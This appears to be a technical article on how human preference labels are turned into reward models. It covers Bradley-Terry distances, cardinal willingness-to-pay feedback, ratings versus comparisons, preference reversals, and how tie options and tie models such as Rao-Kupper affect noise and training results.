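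Unanimous choices don't determine a specific score difference. A 9–1 split gives a difference of 2.20, a 99–1 split gives 4.60 and a 999–1 split gives 6.91, but a unanimous choice is compatible with any large difference. When a reward model is trained on such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart, so the gap grows until other pairs limit it or training ends. In work on Thurstone's method, the psychologist J. P. Guilford recommended leaving out any comparison that split more unevenly than 97.7% to 2.3%.

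The interval information therefore comes from variation in raters' choices. If raters never wavered or differed, every comparison would be unanimous and the data would yield only an order. The near-guesses that raters make on close pairs are therefore useful, although they count as preference noise. Guesses made through carelessness distort the intervals. If raters read only 80% of pairs carefully and guess on the rest, shares of 60%, 90% and 99% become 58%, 82% and 89%, and the reward differences fall from 0.41, 2.20 and 4.60 to 0.32, 1.52 and 2.11. The largest difference shrinks by more than half and the smallest by a fifth, whereas a change of unit would shrink them all by the same proportion.

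### What the distances depend on

According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, developers who apply the formula to raters assume that every answer has a fixed true reward, and that each rater perceives this reward with a personal error and picks the answer that seems better. They also assume that the difference between a rater's errors on the two answers follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of answers. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one produces Thurstone's model.

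The choice between those two curves matters little for moderate splits. The distance for a 90% preference is 5.4 times the distance for a 60% preference under Bradley-Terry and 5.1 times under Thurstone. For a 99% preference the multiples are 11.3 and 9.2, so the largest distances depend more on which curve is assumed.

The assumption that noise is the same for all pairs is harder to justify. Suppose two poems differ in quality by as much as two solutions to an arithmetic problem, but raters' errors are half as large for the solutions. If the poems split raters 75–25, the solutions split them 90–10, and Bradley-Terry estimates the second gap to be twice as large as the first. Stable differences in taste cause a related problem. If three quarters of raters always prefer the shorter answer and the rest always prefer the longer one, the model estimates a difference of 1.10 regardless of how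 strong those preferences are.

Estimating distances also takes a lot of data. If 15 of 20 raters prefer A, the estimated difference is 1.10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models. The Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 for each model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores reliably takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

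Reward models avoid this problem by scoring features of answers rather than estimating a separate number for each answer. If answers that skip a step lose to complete answers in 75% of a thousand comparisons, a reward model can learn a difference of about 1.10 for skipping a step, even if nobody judged any pair twice. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network trained this way approaches the true reward differences as comparisons accumulate. The possible error grows without limit as the preference probability nears 0 or 1, because the same change in probability then corresponds to a larger change in the reward difference. A rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the difference, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. They therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. The proof assumes logistic noise, so it is not evidence that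 real raters' noise is comparable across pairs.

### When order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model needs to get only the order of answers right, not the distances between them, because any change to the rewards that preserves their order leaves the same answer ranked highest. They tested reward models by having a language model write 500 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. They used an existing reward model in place of human raters. Classifiers that took one answer at a time and predicted whether it had won its comparison usually did better than Bradley-Terry models, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

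Only the order of the rewards matters in that test because each prompt is judged separately. In reinforcement learning, the spacing matters too, even on a single prompt, so two sets of rewards with the same order but different spacing produce different language models. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal model's odds between two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a reward difference of 1.10 triples the odds in favour of the better answer, and a difference of 2.20 multiplies them by nine.

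The spacing matters more when improving the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another. This can happen because one set of weights produces all the answers, so an adjustment that improves poems can make medical answers worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started, although the average loss fell. Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much some answers improve and how much others get worse.

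Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three prompts, but A is better by 99.6 units overall. They also prove that no training method that uses only ordinal labels can always find the best model. For example, one model may be better on prompt 1 and another on prompt 2. Two developers may agree on which answer to each prompt is better, while one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. They would supply identical labels, so any such method would give both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

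The proof assumes labels that always report the true order, so it excludes the random variation from which Bradley-Terry recovers distances. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which can't show how often people prefer each answer. This overstates the problem, because a reward model can pool similar pairs. They argue more convincingly that how often people choose an answer shows how reliably they notice that it is better, rather than how much the improvement matters. An answer with an obvious spelling mistake and an answer with dangerous medical advice might both lose to their corrected versions nearly every time, and Bradley-Terry would then treat the two corrections as equally valuable.

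Comparing answers to different prompts might help put all prompts on one scale. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, such comparisons improved the reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. But the simulated rater already scored every answer on a single scale, whereas a person may have no clear view on whether a decent poem is better than a mediocre explanation of tax law.

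### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's alternative is cardinal feedback, which records the size of a preference in units that raters can compare across prompts. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five hired raters, some undergraduates and some freelancers with experience judging model answers. Raters ranked the better answer first and entered the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the data, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Raters reported that entering an amount made each judgement take 6–10% longer.

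One rater gave 6.34 for a proper explanation of data structures over an answer that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another pair, two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", received 0.13. To make raters comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They then replaced the DPO loss with

L = (Δ − w)²

where Δ is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss and w is the stated amount, rescaled for training. The language model thus learns to match the size of each preference instead of always pushing the two answers further apart.

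| Test | DPO | DPO with stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the model that the rater preferred overall, when two models differed on three prompts | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranked new pairs as the rater did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
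| Beat GPT-4's answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The three-prompt test is the most direct evidence, because the raters could say which whole model they preferred. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of 401 cases. In those, the method using stated amounts made an acceptable choice 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times, with both counted as successful when the rater was indifferent. However, the same raters supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, and could have reached a verdict by adding up their own amounts.

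The results from full training runs are weaker. As expected from the argument, the rows show gains on the pairs that raters valued most and losses on style. But both models ranked new pairs hardly better than a coin flip, and the results changed greatly with β, the constant in the DPO loss. At a β of 0.01, accuracy was 50.0% for DPO and 65.0% with stated amounts, and at 0.25 both were 34.0%. On Arena-Hard, the gain was about two more wins per hundred prompts. Whitfill and Slocum obtained a much larger gain, a 50% higher average reward, in a simulation where the training labels were exact reward differences, which no human rater can supply.

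They also present two checks against Bradley-Terry. In the first, rewards trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on choices alone. The amounts therefore contain more than noise, though a model trained to predict amounts should be better at predicting them. In the second, the amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would. That comparison does not test the model, because Bradley-Terry assumes something about how judgements of one pair vary, but not about how true differences vary from pair to pair.

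The amounts are also an imperfect measure. The payments were hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. Each training example came from one rater, and agreement between raters on a small shared set was about 67%. Dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation assumes that all raters find the differences equally important on average, so a rater who rightly considers most of them trivial counts as much as one who considers them vital. Raters also priced improvements to answers that other people had asked for, and those improvements may be worth more or less to the people who asked.

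Whitfill and Slocum prove that unlimited data of this kind would identify the best model if preferences satisfy four conditions. One is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same four conditions in 1947 to show when a single number can represent a person's preferences. Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, where preferences drift, depend on framing and have several dimensions. This objection applies to any method that fits one reward, including Bradley-Terry.

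### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Subtracting one rating from another may be a simpler way to measure the distance between two answers. Wang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2-Preference, for which raters had both scored and compared the same answers. They trained one reward model by regression, minimising the squared error in predicting each answer's helpfulness rating, and others on the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. All the models started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and were tested on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers a higher score.

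| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, using only which answer won | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, also using strength of preference as a loss weight | 92.7% |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with strength of preference | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if training uses all the information in them, and that ratings and comparisons complement each other. The overall scores don't show that each method did better in some categories. Plain Bradley-Terry scored higher than regression on reasoning (97.9% to 95.8%) but lower on difficult chat prompts (80.3% to 84.2%) and safety (90.5% to 94.6%). RewardBench checks only the order of two answers, so these figures don't show which method gets the distances between answers right.

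A regression score has a fixed meaning, such as 4 for "perfectly helpful", so developers can apply one cut-off to answers from many prompts. One of the team's Bradley-Terry models gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which can be interpreted only by comparing them with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The regression model's drawback is that it treats the steps between ratings as equal.

In early experiments, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid collecting comparisons by subtracting one answer's rating from the other's, but Bradley-Terry models trained on these derived preferences did poorly. They suggest that people have different expectations when they rate answers one at a time. Subtraction also produces a tie when both answers get a 3, even if the rater prefers one. Otherwise, the difference in ratings closely tracked the strength of preference, with a correlation of 0.90. However,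 the same raters had scored both answers just before comparing them, and the team had averaged the most similar labels, both of which would raise the correlation.

Agreement is much lower when ratings and comparisons come from independent judgements. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons with a tie option, for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small model. The ratings and comparisons agreed for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs that people judged, and for 42% of the 42,000 pairs that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

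Most of the conflicts between ratings and comparisons in the human data involved ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the methods gave opposite winners. When both methods gave a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time. Ordinary disagreement among raters could explain much of the conflict between methods. Bansal and colleagues checked one rater's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit where only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, agreement between ratings and comparisons was 63.1%, about the same as between raters.

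Their training experiment is better evidence that the method itself matters. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca-7B. Human raters then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the raters compared answers, the comparison-trained model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When they rated answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. With 553 prompts, that 0.7-point gap could easily be chance, but training on comparisons no longer had a clear advantage.

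### Preference reversals

The form of a question can reverse a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between a bet with a high chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize. An example would be a 90% chance of $4 against a 20% chance of $18, which are worth the same on average. Later, the participants named a price for each bet separately. People who had chosen the safer bet often set a higher price on the other one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually not far enough, whereas a choice offers no such starting point. They found reversals again in 1973 among gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino. Ratings of how attractive a bet is resemble choices more than prices, and the chance of winning influences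 them most.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, traced preference reversals mainly to people overpricing bets with a small chance of a large prize. Circular preferences could not adequately explain the reversals. More broadly, they proposed that a feature gets more weight when it has the same units as the response. For example, a prize in dollars gets more weight when people respond with a price.

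Seeing one option at a time can also reverse people's preferences. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to price two second-hand music dictionaries, one in perfect condition with 10,000 entries, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, while those who saw only one offered more if it was the intact one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is easy to recognise. A rater who scores a single answer may likewise penalise a clumsy sentence and fail to notice a missing point that a second answer would have revealed.

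Whitfill and Slocum's raters saw both answers and ranked them before naming an amount, so the amounts could not contradict the rankings within a pair. Amounts and direct choices could still conflict about which of two improvements is larger, and trade-offs between prompts depend on that judgement. In *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) found that willingness to pay favoured improvements to consumer goods over improvements to air quality more than direct choice did. Amounts for model answers might similarly favour improvements that resemble something people buy, such as working code, over a kinder tone. The three-prompt test somewhat eases this concern, because a model chosen from the amounts suited the rater's overall preference in nine cases out of ten.

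## What a tie option does to preference noise

Adding an "about the same" option to a forced choice lets raters report that they see no winner. This helps with some of the five sources of preference noise and makes one worse.

### Five sources of noise, one option

The option suits evenly matched answers best, because raters no longer have to turn near-guesses into full preferences.

A tie option helps less when the noise comes from carelessness. Suppose a rater who skims a pair calls it a tie instead of picking at random, and the developer counts a tie as half a win for each answer. The labels vary less, but their average is the same, so carelessness still weakens the recorded preference. A tie option also doesn't prevent wrong clicks or help a careful rater who misses an error.

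Differences in how strict raters are matter more when ties are allowed. Two raters who perceive the same small lead for A will both choose A if they must pick a winner, but with a tie option the stricter one may call a tie.

With a tie option, people who had no preference until someone asked can say so, if they are willing to. But the option doesn't remove stable differences in taste. If half of raters firmly prefer the long answer about necklaces and half the short one, none of them has a reason to choose a tie. Counting ties as half wins hides this disagreement, because ten ties and a 5–5 split both average 0.5.

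### When ties remove noise without distortion

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state a condition under which ties reduce noise and leave the average intact. They code a win for A as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and assume that

E[Z | x, A, B] = P(A preferred to B)

Here Z is the label, E is its average over raters, and the right-hand side is the share of the population that prefers A. The assumption is that this average stays the same whichever set of labels the raters use. Individual errors can be large as long as they cancel out. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a 1907 article by Francis Galton about a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

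They also show how to construct labels that meet the condition, by mixing one label below the true probability with one above it in proportions that give the right average. If 80% of people prefer A, raters could call a tie (0.5) 40% of the time and choose A (1) 60% of the time, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. Forced choices of 80% for A and 20% for B have the same average but a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.06 for the labels with ties. Three labels with ties available therefore estimate the average as precisely as eight forced choices.

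Every set of labels that meets the condition is a mixture of such two-label patterns, so raters could also use ties less often. If p is the true preference and t is the share of ties, the variance of the labels is p(1 − p) − t/4. With 70% of labels for A, 20% ties and 10% for B, the average is still 0.8 and the variance is 0.11.

The condition is hard to meet because the people who call a tie would have to split evenly if forced to choose. In the example with 40% ties, those who call a tie must include all 20 people in every hundred who would have picked B, and exactly 20 of the 80 who would have picked A.

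Liu, Pan and colleagues then prove that labels that allow ties and meet the condition give a reward model no more room to fit chance patterns than forced choices do. They measure this room by Rademacher complexity, which is computed by attaching a random plus or minus sign to each example's loss and finding the model that makes the total largest. A high value means that some model in the class can fit pure noise well. The proof uses the fact that a coin flip can turn any tie into a forced choice, which adds randomness but no information. The theorem does not establish how much lower the complexity is with ties, or whether it is lower at all.

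### When noise becomes bias

Raters may instead call a tie whenever they are unsure. Suppose a forced choice would favour A by 70% to 30%, but the difference is so slight that everyone chooses "about the same". Each label then counts as 0.5. The variance falls from 0.21 to zero, but the estimated reward difference also falls, from 0.85 to zero. Adding raters would not correct this, because they would all give the same label.

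With enough data, forced choices give a more accurate estimate than the tie. The tie is off by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04. The average of n forced choices has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, which falls below 0.04 once there are six labels. Across the many similar pairs that a reward model learns from, random errors tend to cancel while a consistent bias remains.

Forced choices between seemingly equal answers contain some information. HelpSteer2's raters often showed consistent leanings between answers they had rated equally helpful, and a tie option could have erased those leanings.

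Clearer instructions might reduce the bias. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. By the same logic, a tie would mean the rater expects an even split. But this instruction asks raters to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own, and Liu, Pan and colleagues did not try it on people.

### Experiments with simulated ties

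All the labels in their experiments came from a reward model with 27 billion parameters, whose scores stood in for the population's preferences. They converted its score differences into probabilities, drew labels that met the condition, and trained two small reward models on them. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs, on RewardBench, whose tasks came from outside the training data.

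| Training labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice (0 or 1) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties (0, 0.5 or 1) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1) | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, while going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other. On new pairs from the training dataset, all scores were between 93.3% and 94.0%. When the hinge loss was used instead, ties improved Llama's RewardBench accuracy by only 0.4 points.

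These results show what ties can do if they meet the condition, but they aren't evidence that people's ties meet it. The simulation also exaggerates the benefit of ties. It drew each label from the two values nearest the true probability, so an answer with a 65% chance of winning got either a win or a tie. Ties thus eliminated every label that favoured the worse answer, which no group of human raters would achieve. The amount of noise was also a design choice. The large model's original probabilities clustered near 1, so Liu, Pan and colleagues divided its score differences by 6.7 to make most preferences weak, as they are in real datasets. Without that step, forced choices would have contained far fewer errors for ties to remove.

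A second experiment held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

The gains here are small and uneven. Llama did best with 75% ties and Gemma with 25%, and the differences are mostly no larger than the variation between runs. Training fails when every label is a tie, because a model can minimise the loss by giving every answer the same score. The gains may be small partly because the untied labels always favoured the answer the large model preferred, so there were no wrong labels for ties to replace.

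Ties had a clearer effect on overconfidence. Liu, Pan and colleagues also computed each model's loss against the large model's probabilities. Giving every pair an even chance would yield a loss of 0.69. Without ties, Llama's loss was 1.04 and Gemma's was 6.48, even though both usually picked the right winner. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Training on one-sided labels tends to widen score differences, and tied pairs limit that growth.

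### Models that predict ties

Counting a tie as half a win is one way to use it in training. Another is to give ties their own probability. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that people call a tie when the difference they perceive is too small. With d for the reward difference and α for the threshold,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d − α)

P(B preferred to A) = σ(−d − α)

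P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

Many papers use θ = e^α in place of α. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. For two equally good answers, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so when θ is 5, raters call a tie two times in three.

Other extensions use a different formula for ties or add further influences. One version in *Paired comparisons with ties* includes a term for order, because people in an experiment comparing creams had to apply one of them first. The same term could capture a rater's tendency to favour the answer shown first.

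Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the Rao-Kupper model to argue that forced choices understate reward differences. They assume that people who would call a tie pick at random when they have to choose. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices then learns the difference

d̂ = d + log( (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d)) )

The added term always pulls d̂ towards zero. The table shows its effect for θ = 5.

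| True reward difference | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 0 |
| 1.10 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 0.65 |
| 2.20 | 64% | 34% | 2% | 1.45 |
| 4.60 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 3.66 |

The smallest non-zero difference shrinks by 41% and the largest by 20%. Careless guessing, by contrast, compresses large differences most.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that raters pick at random when forced to choose between answers they would call tied. In the Rao-Kupper model, a rater who calls a tie has usually perceived a small lead for one answer. If a forced choice follows that lead, A wins with probability σ(d) and there is no shrinkage. The leanings in the HelpSteer2 data suggest that real forced choices fall somewhere between picking at random and always following the perceived lead.

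Counting ties as half wins causes the same shrinkage as breaking them by coin flip, because the two have the same average. Both lead to the learned differences in the table. Liu, Pan and colleagues nevertheless consider a tie probability unnecessary for reward learning. They argue that a football forecaster needs to predict draws, but a reward model only has to capture the general direction of preferences. The Rao-Kupper model also requires developers to choose a value for θ, and extending it to five levels would require more constants.

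Their objection holds when only the order of answers matters, because counting ties as half wins preserves that order. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between answers, which this method shrinks unevenly. Developers could estimate θ from the share of ties in their data instead of tuning it by trial and error, although that share depends partly on how the rating form is designed.

### What tie models gain in training

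Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested a correction for the shrinkage on HH-RLHF, which has no tie labels. With a 160-million-parameter language model, accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 53.3% with ordinary DPO to 60.4% with a θ of 5. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with each method and had two larger models compare the answers. The corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons according to Llama 3 and 53.7% according to Qwen2.

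They used the same two large models to identify ties, meaning pairs whose answers were equally good. Llama 3 labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labeled 3,553. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, they built smaller datasets with different shares of ties. As the share rose, the tie model won more often against DPO, and it did best when every pair was a tie.

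In that last result, the tie model may have done better than ordinary DPO only because it avoided learning from noise, without having learned anything about quality. Ordinary DPO had to treat the original winner of each tied pair as truly better, while the tie model learned to treat the two answers as equal. This would reconcile the result with the collapse at 100% ties in the other study. A comparison with the language model before training would help to test this explanation. Liu, Ge and Zhu acknowledge that their main limitation is the lack of human tie labels.

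Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, build the Rao-Kupper model into DPO. With Δ for the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, their loss for a pair with a winner is −log σ(Δ − α). For a tie it is

L = −log( (e^(2α) − 1) / ((1 + e^(Δ+α))(1 + e^(−Δ+α))) )

The loss for two tied answers is lowest when Δ is 0. If training has moved the answers apart, the loss pushes them back together, whereas DPO would keep raising one and lowering the other.

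They set α to 0.5 and trained two language models, Mistral and Llama 3, on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. They counted pairs with identical scores as ties. The table shows average results on six tests of knowledge and common sense. Before this training, Mistral scored 69.3 and Llama 3 scored 71.1.

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
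|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beats DPO in every row, but most of its advantage has little to do with ties. Its biggest lead, 4.8 points, came on Mistral with no ties in the data, when the only difference from DPO was the α in the loss for clear winners. Adding the best share of ties to the data raised TODO's score by 0.15 points on Mistral and 0.10 on Llama 3. The tests have right answers, so they measure whether training preserved the models' abilities more than whether it taught them people's preferences.

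Accuracy in predicting preferences is a more direct test. On UltraFeedback, adding 20% ties reduced TODO's accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4%. On Chatbot Arena conversations labeled by people, adding 17% ties raised TODO's accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. The Arena result is the best evidence here that a tie model can learn from human ties, but it comes from one dataset and one language model.

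### What people do when there is nothing to prefer

Food scientists have tested how people use a tie option by giving them two samples of the same product. An ideal rater would always answer "no preference". Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran such tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When the product was potato chips and the response sheet had a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose that option, whether it came first, second or third. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans did.

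Later studies found similar behaviour. Lam, King and colleagues (2018) had 90 consumers compare chips and fruit drinks using three kinds of test. In each kind, fewer than 30% chose "no preference". Even people who gave consistent preferences within one kind of test were inconsistent across the three. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) describes a general tendency to state a preference, which makes preferences look more common than they are.

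One likely reason is that asking people to compare two things suggests that the things differ. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, used pairs of identical chips, orange juices and cookies to measure this kind of pressure from the test.

If raters of model answers behaved like the chip eaters, a tie option would remove less than a third of the noise on evenly matched pairs. With 30% ties and an even split among the rest, the variance of a label falls from 0.25 to 0.175. The comparison with food is loose, because anyone can see that two texts are identical, while tasters can less easily be sure that two chips taste the same. Pairs of paraphrases that experts consider equally good would be a closer equivalent to the chips.

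The wording of the form also affects how often raters choose a tie. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference" instead of one, their combined share rose to as much as 60%. In the Rao-Kupper model, 30% ties between equal items correspond to a θ of about 1.9, and 60% to a θ of 4. Guo and colleagues' θ implies 24% ties and Liu, Ge and Zhu's implies 67%, so the two papers assume very different raters. Neither paper estimated θ from how people use a tie option.

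Results from identical pairs can serve as a baseline. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses the "identicality norm", the share of people who report a preference between identical samples of a given type of product. A company can check whether people prefer one recipe more often than this norm would predict. But an earlier test of this kind produced too many false alarms unless the norm came from a very large sample. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using identical pairs to identify and exclude people who avoid the "no preference" option. If 70% of people state a preference between identical samples, a single such pair would exclude most of the panel.

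Analysts must also decide how to count ties. Quirk's, a market-research publication, lists three methods. Suppose 48 people prefer A, 32 prefer B and 20 have no preference. Splitting the ties evenly, which is the same as counting each tie as half a win, gives A 58%. Discarding the ties gives A 60%. Splitting them in proportion to the other votes also gives A 60%, but it treats 80 opinions as 100, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

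### Agreement with and without ties

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people agree when they can choose a tie. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions.

| Labels included | Agreement, first part | Agreement, second part | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
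| All, including ties | 63% | 67% | 33% |
| Only pairs on which both raters chose a winner | 81% | 82% | 50% |

On a rough estimate, the tie option hardly changes how well raters agree. Agreement is at least 15 points higher in the second row, but that row omits a third of the comparisons, probably the hardest third. If raters had flipped coins on those in the first part, overall agreement would have been about 71%. Corrected for chance, that is 0.41, compared with 0.45 for the actual labels with ties.

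Raters still agreed on ties more often than chance would predict. The vote counts imply that when one rater called a tie, a second did too about 43% of the time in the first part and 53% in the second, although ties made up only about 22% of all labels. In the remaining cases, roughly half, the second rater chose a winner. Even with a tie option, two raters who each chose a winner chose opposite ones in nearly a fifth of cases.

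Model raters use ties differently. The models Zheng and colleagues tested always called a tie when the two answers were identical. When the answers were similar but not identical, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65.0% of cases after the answers were swapped, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 did so in 23.8%. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, so many of their model ties reflect inconsistent verdicts rather than a judgement that the answers were equal.

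In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called ties on just 4.25% of single-turn queries. It picked the same winner as people in 2,298 comparisons and the opposite winner in 1,102. A method that scored answers by the key facts they contained picked the same winner in 1,862 and the opposite winner in 817. In comparisons where both the method and the person chose a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with people 68% of the time and the fact-based method 70%. The fact-based method declared fewer winners, which reduced the number of opposite picks but made its remaining verdicts only slightly more reliable.

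### What draws in arenas mean

On sites such as Chatbot Arena, a draw moves two models' ratings closer together, as it would for chess players. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* whether a draw shows that two models are equally capable. They analysed about 160,000 comparisons from three arena datasets, where draws made up roughly 30–40% of votes. They tested four rating systems, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings.

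Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions, even though draws were still among the results being predicted. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% depending on the rating system. For Bradley-Terry on one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

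To find out when draws happen, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often draws happened, except that they were slightly rarer in the tenth of matches with the largest gaps.

This evidence is about models and does not carry over directly to reward learning, which scores individual answers. If a strong model and a weak one both correctly name the capital of France, the tie reveals little about which model is better, but it is accurate evidence that the two answers are equally good. Reward model training should therefore include such ties, even if leaderboard rankings should exclude them.

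The finding raises a concern about discarding ties, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2-Preference. If ties are most common on easy, factual prompts, leaving them out shifts the training data towards harder and more subjective prompts. The reward model then has fewer examples from which to learn when a difference in wording does not matter.

### Equal, cannot tell, both bad

A single tie button combines at least three judgements, and each calls for different treatment in training.

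| What the rater means | What it reveals | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | The reward difference is near zero | Train the scores to be equal |
| I cannot tell which is better | Little about the difference, but something about the rater or task | Ask a better-qualified rater, or leave the pair out |
| Both answers are bad | Both scores should be low | Record quality separately, or write better answers |

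A half win fits only the first of these meanings. Suppose a rater without programming experience compares two pieces of code, one of which contains a security flaw. If the rater chooses "about the same" to mean "I cannot tell", counting the answer as a half win trains the reward model to ignore the flaw. The Rao-Kupper model has the same problem, because it also assumes that tied answers are close in quality.

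A tie doesn't record whether both answers were good or both were bad. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a tie between two dangerous answers has the same effect as a tie between two excellent ones. Some projects distinguish these cases. HelpSteer2-Preference had a separate option for pairs with no valid response, and Liu, Ge and Zhu let their model raters answer "Neither" or "Both" when asked which response was more helpful. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* instead counts pairs of poor answers as ties, which makes its tie rate harder to interpret.

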